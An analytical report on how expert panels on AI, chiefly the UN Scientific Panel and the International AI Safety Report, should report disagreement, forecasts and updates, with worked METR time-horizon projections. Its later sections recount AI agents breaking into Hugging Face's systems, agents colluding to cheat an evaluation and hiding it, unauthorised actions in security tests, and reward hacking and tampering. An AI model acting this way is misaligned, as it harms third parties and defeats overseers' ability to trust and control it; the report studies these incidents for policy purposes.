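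A hypothetical sceptic in the report illustrates why even a good question changes people's estimates so little. This person puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average is still 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), as it should be if the forecasts are consistent. Even after the warning sign appeared, the sceptic's estimate would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

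The two groups disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about the more distant future. Both thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. They said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would influence them more. The Hugging Face break-in may be such a demonstration, and asking the same people the same questions again would show whether it changed their views.

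The label "sceptic" is slightly misleading here. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A report that gave only the two medians would miss that, for this person, the disagreement over probabilities makes no difference to what governments should do.

A panel can't use the results to estimate how common either view is. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed with each other, and found much of the concerned group through one network. The debate took place shortly after the release of GPT-4, so the participants didn't know about the systems or incidents of 2026.

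#### Later work

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues returned to the limits of adversarial collaboration in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Risk Analysis, 2025). The Asterisk essay is an informal exercise of the same kind, and it fits the earlier result that opponents broadly agree about the next few years but disagree sharply about what follows. If so, panels shouldn't count on data from those years to settle the dispute.

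*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses an algorithm to map the arguments that well-known proponents and critics of AI made on a popular podcast. It likewise finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and less about moral values. This method is quicker than two months of moderated debate, but podcast guests may prefer to argue about facts even when their values differ.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, finds that those who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so this finding does not show that reading more would make the others worry. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project stayed sceptical after a median of 80 hours. But the survey covers different people, so ignorance may still explain some of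 the doubt among AI researchers.

### Ways to report a split

Once a panel knows what its experts disagree about, it has several ways to tell readers.

| Method | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus text | What nearly all members accept | Readers can't see who disagrees, or about what |
| Map of positions | The competing views and the reasons for them | A rare view can look as common as a widespread one |
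| Named dissents | Who rejects a finding, and why | Members may keep quiet to avoid trouble with employers or governments |
| Delphi method | How far apart the experts are before and after they see each other's reasons | Some experts may move towards the middle just to conform |

The 2026 Safety Report summarises the disagreement about jobs briefly and well. Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect only modest effects on total employment, while others think wages and employment could fall significantly. They trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour minister can follow evidence on both questions. The summary would be even better if it gave some idea of how many economists hold each view.

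Named dissents, which the Safety Report's 2024 rules allowed government nominees to make, suit a member who has specific evidence against a finding. But a government that dislikes a report can quote the one dissenter and ignore everyone else. Publishing a count without names, such as "34 of 40 members agree", puts less pressure on individuals but doesn't show what the other six think.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It hides the experts' identities from each other, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without knowing it. Each expert gives an estimate and the reasons for it. An organiser then circulates a summary of all the answers, and the experts revise theirs in private, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity matters for AI, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of whether participants would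 change their minds was whether their peers did. But the summary shows everyone where the majority stands, so the estimates can converge even if nobody has offered a better argument.

Delphi organisers often report the median, which can be misleading when experts form two camps. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, every sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 2% or less and every concerned participant put it at 2.4% or more. The median of all 22 estimates is therefore 2.2%, and the mean is about 12%. Both are far from the typical view in either group. A panel with such results should publish the whole spread and describe the two camps.

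Narayanan and Kapoor would object to publishing these probabilities at all. They argue that there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to present a median as a measurement. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues found from the numbers that the two groups gave similar estimates for the next thousand years but very different ones for this century, which would have been hard to learn from words alone.

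A map of positions is the best choice for most large disputes about AI. Delphi rounds can supplement it where the question has a numerical answer. Any member should be able to add a signed dissent. A consensus text is fine for the many findings that nobody seriously disputes.

### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". Yet its July 2026 report has only a blanket statement of broad consensus, which no member has to fully endorse. The executive summary mentions no question on which experts disagree. On jobs, the panel writes that technology can create new work if countries make the right investments, and that workers risk displacement if they don't. This may well be true, but it leaves out that economists disagree about how much work there will be.

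Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed broad consensus". They consider disagreement normal among forty experts from different disciplines and regions, and think the panel is valuable because it could make disputes visible. They want the panel to publish what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all forty members object to something, whereas the panel only allows for that possibility.

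The panel has a reasonable defence. It had less than four months and called its report preliminary. Broad agreement among people from 37 countries is informative, and a text full of reservations would be hard for officials to use. Members who worry about how their governments or employers would react may also speak more freely if nobody publishes their objections.

This is a better reason for the panel not to report disagreements among its own members than for it not to report disagreements in the research. The panel can write that economists disagree about jobs, or that computer scientists disagree about misaligned AI, without revealing how any member voted. It could also publish a threshold for consensus without exposing anyone. Until it does, readers can check whether the report smooths over disagreements by comparing its sentences with what individual members have published on the same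 subject. If two members have taken opposite positions in print and the report has one mild sentence, that sentence probably hides a disagreement.

### What a consensus can leave out

In its 2007 climate assessment, the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because the IPCC found no basis in the literature for estimating them. The report stated this exclusion, but it was easy to miss beside such precise numbers. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, that a panel that concentrates on what its members can agree on may leave out the unlikely but severe outcomes that policymakers most need to hear about.

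Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, suggest that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had often been too cautious. They explain that scientists value restraint, so a researcher risks more by making an alarming claim than by understating a danger. Oppenheimer was an author of both articles, so the two are not independent evidence.

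The IPCC has since found a better way to report extreme outcomes. In 2021, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It separately reported that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and assigned low confidence to that projection. Planners can use the likely range for a seaside car park and take the higher figure into account for a nuclear power station.

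Members of an expert panel on AI may all err in the same direction on the speed of progress. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Leading systems reached gold-medal performance in 2025. One forecast is weak evidence about panels, but a panel whose members had all underestimated AI progress in mathematics would have reported a confident consensus on the wrong date.

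A panel could underestimate how quickly AI improves and still overestimate how quickly each improvement leads to harm. Dramatic warnings about AI attract attention and sometimes funding, and people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to join a panel on AI safety than people who find the subject overblown. Test results can also make harm look closer than it is, as the trial with novices in a biology laboratory suggested. The two series are too new for anyone to have properly checked for either error.

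A consensus can also hide the most optimistic views. If a few members think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, the report should include that view as well as the view of those who put the risk at 50%.

### What is known and what people extrapolate

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. This distinction could help with reporting disagreement. A former Anthropic employee had recently said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a member of the UN Panel and an executive at Google DeepMind, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful".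 Her employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but Maria Ressa, who has no such tie, also complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much.

Bengio's distinction between what is known and what is plausibly extrapolated works only if a panel applies it to both sides. The expectation that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is also an extrapolation, based on earlier technologies, and being less frightening doesn't make it a fact. The panel also needs to explain why it calls an extrapolation plausible, since each camp finds its own plausible. Experts may also agree that an incident happened but disagree about what it means, as they do with benchmark scores.

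On loss of control, a panel could write: "AI agents have violated instructions in experiments, and in the summer of 2026 agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. Some researchers extrapolate from such evidence that much more capable systems could escape human control, because training can give them unintended goals that tests fail to reveal. Others expect that people will not give unreliable systems important tasks and that ordinary security measures will contain most failures. The two sides disagree most about whether AI will soon automate AI research and, if it does, how much faster AI will improve."

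## Reporting forecasts and scenarios

Reviewing studies of existing systems cannot settle whether AI will soon automate AI research. A panel can still inform governments by extending a measured trend, asking people for probabilities, or describing several possible futures without saying how likely each is.

| Tool | What readers get | How it fails | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | A number and a date | The trend bends, or the answer depends on which years the analyst used | The first and last year of the data, and the result for other periods |
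| Elicited probabilities | How likely informed people think an event is | Respondents share a bias or misunderstand the question | The exact question, who answered, the spread, and how earlier forecasts turned out |
| Scenarios without probabilities | Several futures to plan for | Readers guess the odds themselves | Which observations would rule each scenario out |

### How the 2026 Safety Report used them

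Bengio and colleagues used all three tools in their chapter on capabilities by 2030. They based the trend on METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents complete 80% of the time had doubled about every seven months. If this continues, they write, agents could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2030 estimate is cautious, since at this rate a task length of 30 minutes at the end of 2025 would grow to about 58 hours by the start of 2030 and 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, by the end of that year.

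They also extrapolate the computing power used to train the largest models, but give two different results. The chapter's summary projects 125-fold growth by 2030, while the main text projects roughly 3,000-fold growth. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, over three years in the first case (5³ = 125) and five in the second (5⁵ = 3,125). Stating the first and last year beside each figure would probably have exposed the mismatch.

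Several of the elicited forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute. For example, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The source appears to be a survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters that METR (2025) ran with the institute. Bengio and colleagues do not give the group sizes, and in a group of eight, one or two people can shift the median by changing their minds.

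*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes four scenarios. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they make too many mistakes to work without close supervision. If it slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues, they complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

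Bengio and colleagues conclude that all four scenarios are plausible and that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. This is honest, but it leaves a minister with a range from stagnation to machines that outperform people, which is still useful for testing plans. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK's Government Office for Science presents its own scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy and adds that "they are not predictions". A ministry can check whether a retraining programme would help workers both if AI stalls and if it accelerates. If the programme would help in only one case, the ministry has to judge how likely that case is without help from the scenarios.

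Scenarios also go out of date. In the OECD's first scenario, gains level off after 2025, but models kept improving quickly in 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### One measurement, three projections

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. Projecting this to 31 December 2026, 402 days later, takes one formula:

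H = 320 × 2^(402 / d)

Here H is the horizon in minutes and d is the doubling time in days. METR calculated three doubling times, which differ in how far back the data go.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.05 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.07 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.54 | 124 hours |

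The lowest projection is less than three days of work for a skilled person, and the highest is more than three weeks. All three projections start from the same measurement, so they differ only because of the choice of years. Replacing the 320 minutes with METR's earlier estimate of 289 minutes would lower the highest projection only from 124 to 112 hours.

The starting point is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. This uncertainty spans a factor of 4.3, compared with 5.6 for the choice of years. The factor for the choice of years grows the further ahead one projects, while the factor for the starting point stays the same. After two years, the fastest and slowest trends would differ by a factor of 23. Combining both uncertainties widens the range for the end of 2026 to 12–282 hours.

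There are good arguments for both a long and a short period. A long one includes more models, so a single bad measurement matters less, but it picks up a real change later because it averages in years when developers built AI quite differently. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give 69 hours instead of 124. METR thinks its new tasks reflect a slightly different trend because they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

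The first results for Opus 4.5 also gave some reason to doubt the fastest trend, because its 50% horizon jumped while its 80% horizon hardly changed. In the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons*, one participant said a friend suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

#### What later measurements can confirm

Extrapolating the three trends gives horizons of about 12, 17 and 29 hours for the end of June 2026. That month, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, using its usual rule for handling cheating. This is closest to the slowest trend, but the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes all three predictions, and METR did not consider the estimate robust.

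The projections for the end of the year are harder to check. The tasks in METR's January set take a person at most 30 hours, so they might show that a projection of 22 hours was too low but could not distinguish 45 hours from 124. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

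Other evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

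This is evidence against the slowest trend, but it doesn't confirm the fastest, because the index is not a time horizon and covers only one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

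The 1.9 figure includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no change in the rate. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because only a faster rate would keep widening the gap with the old trend.

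A report could accurately say, "If past growth continued, leading AI agents at the end of 2026 would complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 22 to 124 hours, depending on which years the projection uses. Current tests cannot confirm the upper part of this range."

### How expert forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model in 2026 would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. But there were only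 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the median expert had expected about two.

Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Experts had given AI only an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one such surprise proves little, but several in a row suggest a bias. The FrontierMath forecast in the Safety Report was probably too low as well. The UN Panel put the top score at 88% in July 2026, so AI passed the level expected for 2030 about four years early, unless the Panel used a different set of problems.

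*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. The median expert also gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching an eight-hour 80% horizon. Yet even if the horizon doubled only every 196.5 days from the 1.5 hours known when the survey opened, it would reach eight hours in August 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they gave the trend little weight.

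These misses all concern tests, so a panel shouldn't adjust forecasts about jobs or harm upwards to compensate.

People who expect rapid change have also been surprised. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the AI Futures Project set its scenario AI 2027 in the year its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the single most likely, although his median was already 2028. At the end of 2025 the group postponed its dates, and Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In November 2026 the group returned to 2027, largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

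#### What the question does to the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the largest up to then, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the survey fourteen months earlier, the corresponding year was 2060. Some of that change may be due to a different mix of respondents, since the earlier survey covered two publication venues and the later one covered six.

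The wording of the question affected the forecast far more. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines beating people at every task. That gap is more than five times the shift between the two surveys. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always produced very different answers. If a panel quotes only one of the dates, readers can't tell that the forecast depends on the wording.

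Even professional forecasters can misreport the answers to a question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of them would, at the end of 2030, say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone certain of moderate progress might still answer that 30% of the panel would call it slow. That 30% is a prediction about colleagues' opinions, not the probability of slow progress. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it had presented the answers.

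A median also doesn't show how much expert forecasts vary. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's first white paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of this variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Readers should also check who took part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts. Researchers could track 826 invitations, and 20% of the people who received them completed the survey. Other participants had nominated themselves. People who make time for a survey on AI risk may worry more about that risk than those who ignore the invitation.

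### Artificial general intelligence in 2050, or a superhuman researcher in 2027

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to be more than twenty years apart, but they describe different events under different conditions.

| | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Event | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Superhuman AI Researcher: AI that can take over AI research |
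| Forecast | Median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | Likely in 2027 |
| Condition | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. With that chance included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, interpolating between 2050 and 2065. The institute's definition also requires a product on the market at a limited price, whereas a company could use an AI researcher internally long before selling one.

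The AI Futures Project's milestone of a system that can automate all white-collar work is closer to the institute's AGI. Its members, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The institute's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). The two groups therefore disagree sharply, even allowing for their different definitions.

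Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, because the institute's experts answered about six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared. Mowshowitz had read the assessment and thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction, but still puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The condition in the last row also affects how to score the forecast. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and several competitors supported him. If companies slow down and no such system appears in 2027, that will not prove the AI Futures Project wrong. A panel that drops the condition turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional prediction that such a system will appear in 2027.

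### Probabilities for events without precedent

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They point out that forecasters have no similar past events or tested theory to work from, and that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating the chances of very rare events. It would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell whether a forecaster who says 1% should have said 0.1%, and for extinction there are none. They also think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people reasons they can examine, which a forecaster's personal estimate does not provide.

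Past forecasts give their argument some support. Experts have misjudged benchmark scores only months ahead, and rewording a question can change the predicted date by decades. The same methods are unlikely to work better for predicting a catastrophe later this century.

Defenders of such forecasts reply that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion. The rule is worth its price if that chance is above 0.4%, because halving a 0.4% chance reduces the expected loss by $1 billion a year. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has estimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute says its surveys should bring "precise, policy-relevant predictions" into the debate, so that people can at least compare such assumptions.

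The reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't show that an expert's number improves the judgement. A panel can avoid some of the difficulty by calculating the break-even point, because it then only has to ask whether credible estimates lie above or below that point. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. A measure worth taking at any probability above 0.05% would be justified on either estimate. If the break-even point were 5%, the choice would depend on which group is right.

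Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, so the two sides mainly disagree about costly restrictions that only a high probability would justify. For decisions about those restrictions, a panel should report the full range of estimates, the exact question asked, and the kinds of people who answered. It can report forecasts more freely when they can soon be checked, such as next year's longest time horizon, provided it also publishes how its earlier forecasts turned out.

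## Keeping a report current

Governments keep using an assessment long after its cut-off date for evidence. A statement about frontier AI that was true then may be wrong by the time an official reads it, and the text will not show that it is outdated.

### From cut-off date to replacement

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. It appeared on 3 February 2026, a year after the previous edition. If the next edition also takes a year, officials who rely on this one in early 2027 will be using evidence at least 14 months old.

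The UN Panel worked faster. When its co-chair Maria Ressa introduced the *Preliminary Report* at a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, she said the members had written it in "about a month and a half". She added that the report's numbers ran through May, which "already feels like a while ago".

| Report | Evidence up to | Published | Replacement | Age of evidence at publication | Age at replacement |
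|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, second edition | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About February 2027, if the yearly rhythm holds | 2 months | 14 months |
| UN *Preliminary Report* | End of May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | May 2027 | 1 month | About 12 months |

The Safety Report's writers used their extra month partly for outside review of the text, which is 220 pages long and has contributions from 100 experts, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The UN Panel postponed outside review, probably because its report had to be ready for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July.

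Old editions also stay online, and people keep finding them. The UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* page offers the interim report of May 2024 and directs visitors to the full edition of January 2025. Every superseded edition should carry a notice like this, which is quick to write.

### How fast a number ages

Suppose a report gives a figure for something that doubles every d months. When t months have passed since the cut-off date, the report understates it by a factor of

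2^(t / d)

The UN Panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete. These give the following factors:

| Months since the cut-off date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (UN report at publication) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 (Safety Report at publication) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 (UN report when its successor is due) | 8 | 3.3 |
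| 14 (Safety Report after another year) | 11 | 4 |

When a report is published, the error from ageing figures is small compared with the uncertainty of the measurements. METR's revised time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and the upper end of its interval was 729 minutes, 2.3 times as high. If time horizons double every four months, a figure becomes too low by the same factor in just under five months. After that, a reader gains more from finding a newer figure than from studying the error range of the old one.

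Counting from the cut-off date understates a report's age, because the tests in it took place earlier. The Safety Report's 50% time horizon of just over two hours probably describes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By the time the report appeared, METR had measured 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, compared with 138 for GPT-5. The printed figure was therefore too low by a factor of 2.1, which corresponds to about four months of ageing, not the two counted from the cut-off date. Readers can judge the age of a result more accurately by counting from the test date, where the report gives it.

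The formula applies only to the measured quantity, and only while the trend lasts. The panel had written only about certain software tasks, but Business Standard (2026) reported that the "task complexity" of AI was doubling every four to seven months.

It also doesn't work for scores with a maximum. The UN Panel's top score on Humanity's Last Exam was 45%, which can double only once before it passes 100%. On FrontierMath, the panel reported a top score of 88%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems. The panel's score was too low by a factor of only 1.1, but the failure rate it implied was five times too high (12% against 2.4%).

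However, these scores come from different sets of problems. The panel's series begins in January 2025, six months before Tier 4 existed, so at least its early scores come from easier problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also published a corrected version in June 2026, after the panel's series ends. Harder problems should lower scores and corrections should raise them, so the fivefold drop in failures is only a rough guide to progress. A later edition couldn't fix this by printing a newer score, because the benchmark is now saturated.

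### Ways to update between editions

The Safety Report's first Key Update, published in October 2025, argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". Panels and governments can keep up between annual reports in several ways, but each involves less review or narrower coverage.

| Remedy | What readers gain | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Key Update | A fresh account of a few subjects within the year | Breadth, since the other chapters stay as they were |
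| Thematic brief | Analysis of one event or subject within weeks | Breadth, and often outside review before publication |
| Living review | An answer that takes in each new study | Breadth, and a stable text to cite |
| Dashboard | New entries within days | Review, and usually any weighing of the evidence |
| Trend report from a government institute | Test results that nobody else has | Breadth, and some independence from government |

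The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* covers only risk management and technical safeguards, so a labour minister who wanted newer evidence on jobs had to wait for the February edition. Readers of an update also have to work out which sentences of the full report are still current. A list of superseded statements at the front of the update would show them.

Living reviews come from medicine. Reviewers repeat their search on a fixed schedule, perhaps every month, add any new studies and publish a numbered version. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization updated its drug advice this way. In November 2020, it advised against remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trials, it suggested the drug for people with mild illness at high risk of getting worse. A yearly report could have left the old advice in place for months.

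The method suits a narrow question with a steady supply of comparable studies, such as whether AI has reduced young workers' employment. It would be impractical for a whole report, because the team would have to search for, grade and check evidence for every new version. Frequent updates also raise the risk of false positives. If a team tests the accumulated data at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches, it has about a 14% chance of finding an effect at some point even if none exists, unless it sets a stricter threshold.

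Dashboards are updated fastest. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, two months before the UN Panel wrote about the incident. But an AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the information does not represent its official views. The entry attributes the incident to a "malfunction" of the AI system but gives no evidence for this. Whether the system malfunctioned, or did what its training and surroundings encouraged, later became the main dispute about the UN brief.

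Government institutes can report what they see in their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The Indian Express article *After incidents involving AI agents* says that on 4 August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. An expert panel that reviews only published work would have learned of this only once it was public. However, the institute is part of a government department, and its minister called the disclosure "exactly what AISI was set up to do". Its reports also cover only what it chooses to test.

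No single method can replace the yearly edition. A panel could keep living reviews of two or three disputed questions, publish briefs on sudden events, and leave raw counts to dashboards run by others. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far chosen briefs. In July it promised to update its report "progressively throughout the year", and its first brief is an example of such an update.

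### From the break-in to the brief

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish.

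Three days later OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported. It published the 38-page report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, published a separate investigation the same day. The UN Panel's brief followed on 21 September.

The brief came out 62 days after OpenAI's admission. For the first 36 of those days, the panel had no technical report to work from. Writing faster could have saved at most 26 days, unless the members had relied on company announcements. For an incident inside a private company, much of the delay depends on when the company publishes.

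The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. Critics had complained in Tech Policy Press in July that the panel's reports follow a political calendar it does not control, and that calendar probably influenced the brief's release date too. Some signs of haste remain. The panel's web page gives the brief two slightly different titles, and the press release prints one long sentence twice.

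### What evidence the panel had

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. These sources are not fully independent of each other. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI enlisted METR and Redwood and asked them to assess only one part of the incident. Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI therefore comes from OpenAI's own account or from records the company let others see.

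Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's August report includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, whereas METR's report from the same month includes some. Anyone who wants to judge what the agents were trying to do therefore depends heavily on the METR and Redwood investigation.

Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. In its notice of 16 July, the company concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, before OpenAI had offered any explanation. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented the agents' independence to excuse itself. But Hugging Face could only see what reached its own systems, so its records contain little evidence of why the agents acted.

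### What the panel concluded and what it declined to predict

The panel concluded that the agents had worked together to cheat on an evaluation, a goal their developers had not assigned, and had gone to great lengths to hide it. In passages quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the members distinguish this from errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which greater capability usually reduces. When a system competently pursues the wrong goal, greater capability can make matters worse, because the system gets better at finding loopholes and concealing what it does.

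The panel members trace such goals to training. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as a pupil might by memorising the answers to an old exam. In reward tampering, the model interferes with the scoring itself. The panel also notes that AI failures can cross national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

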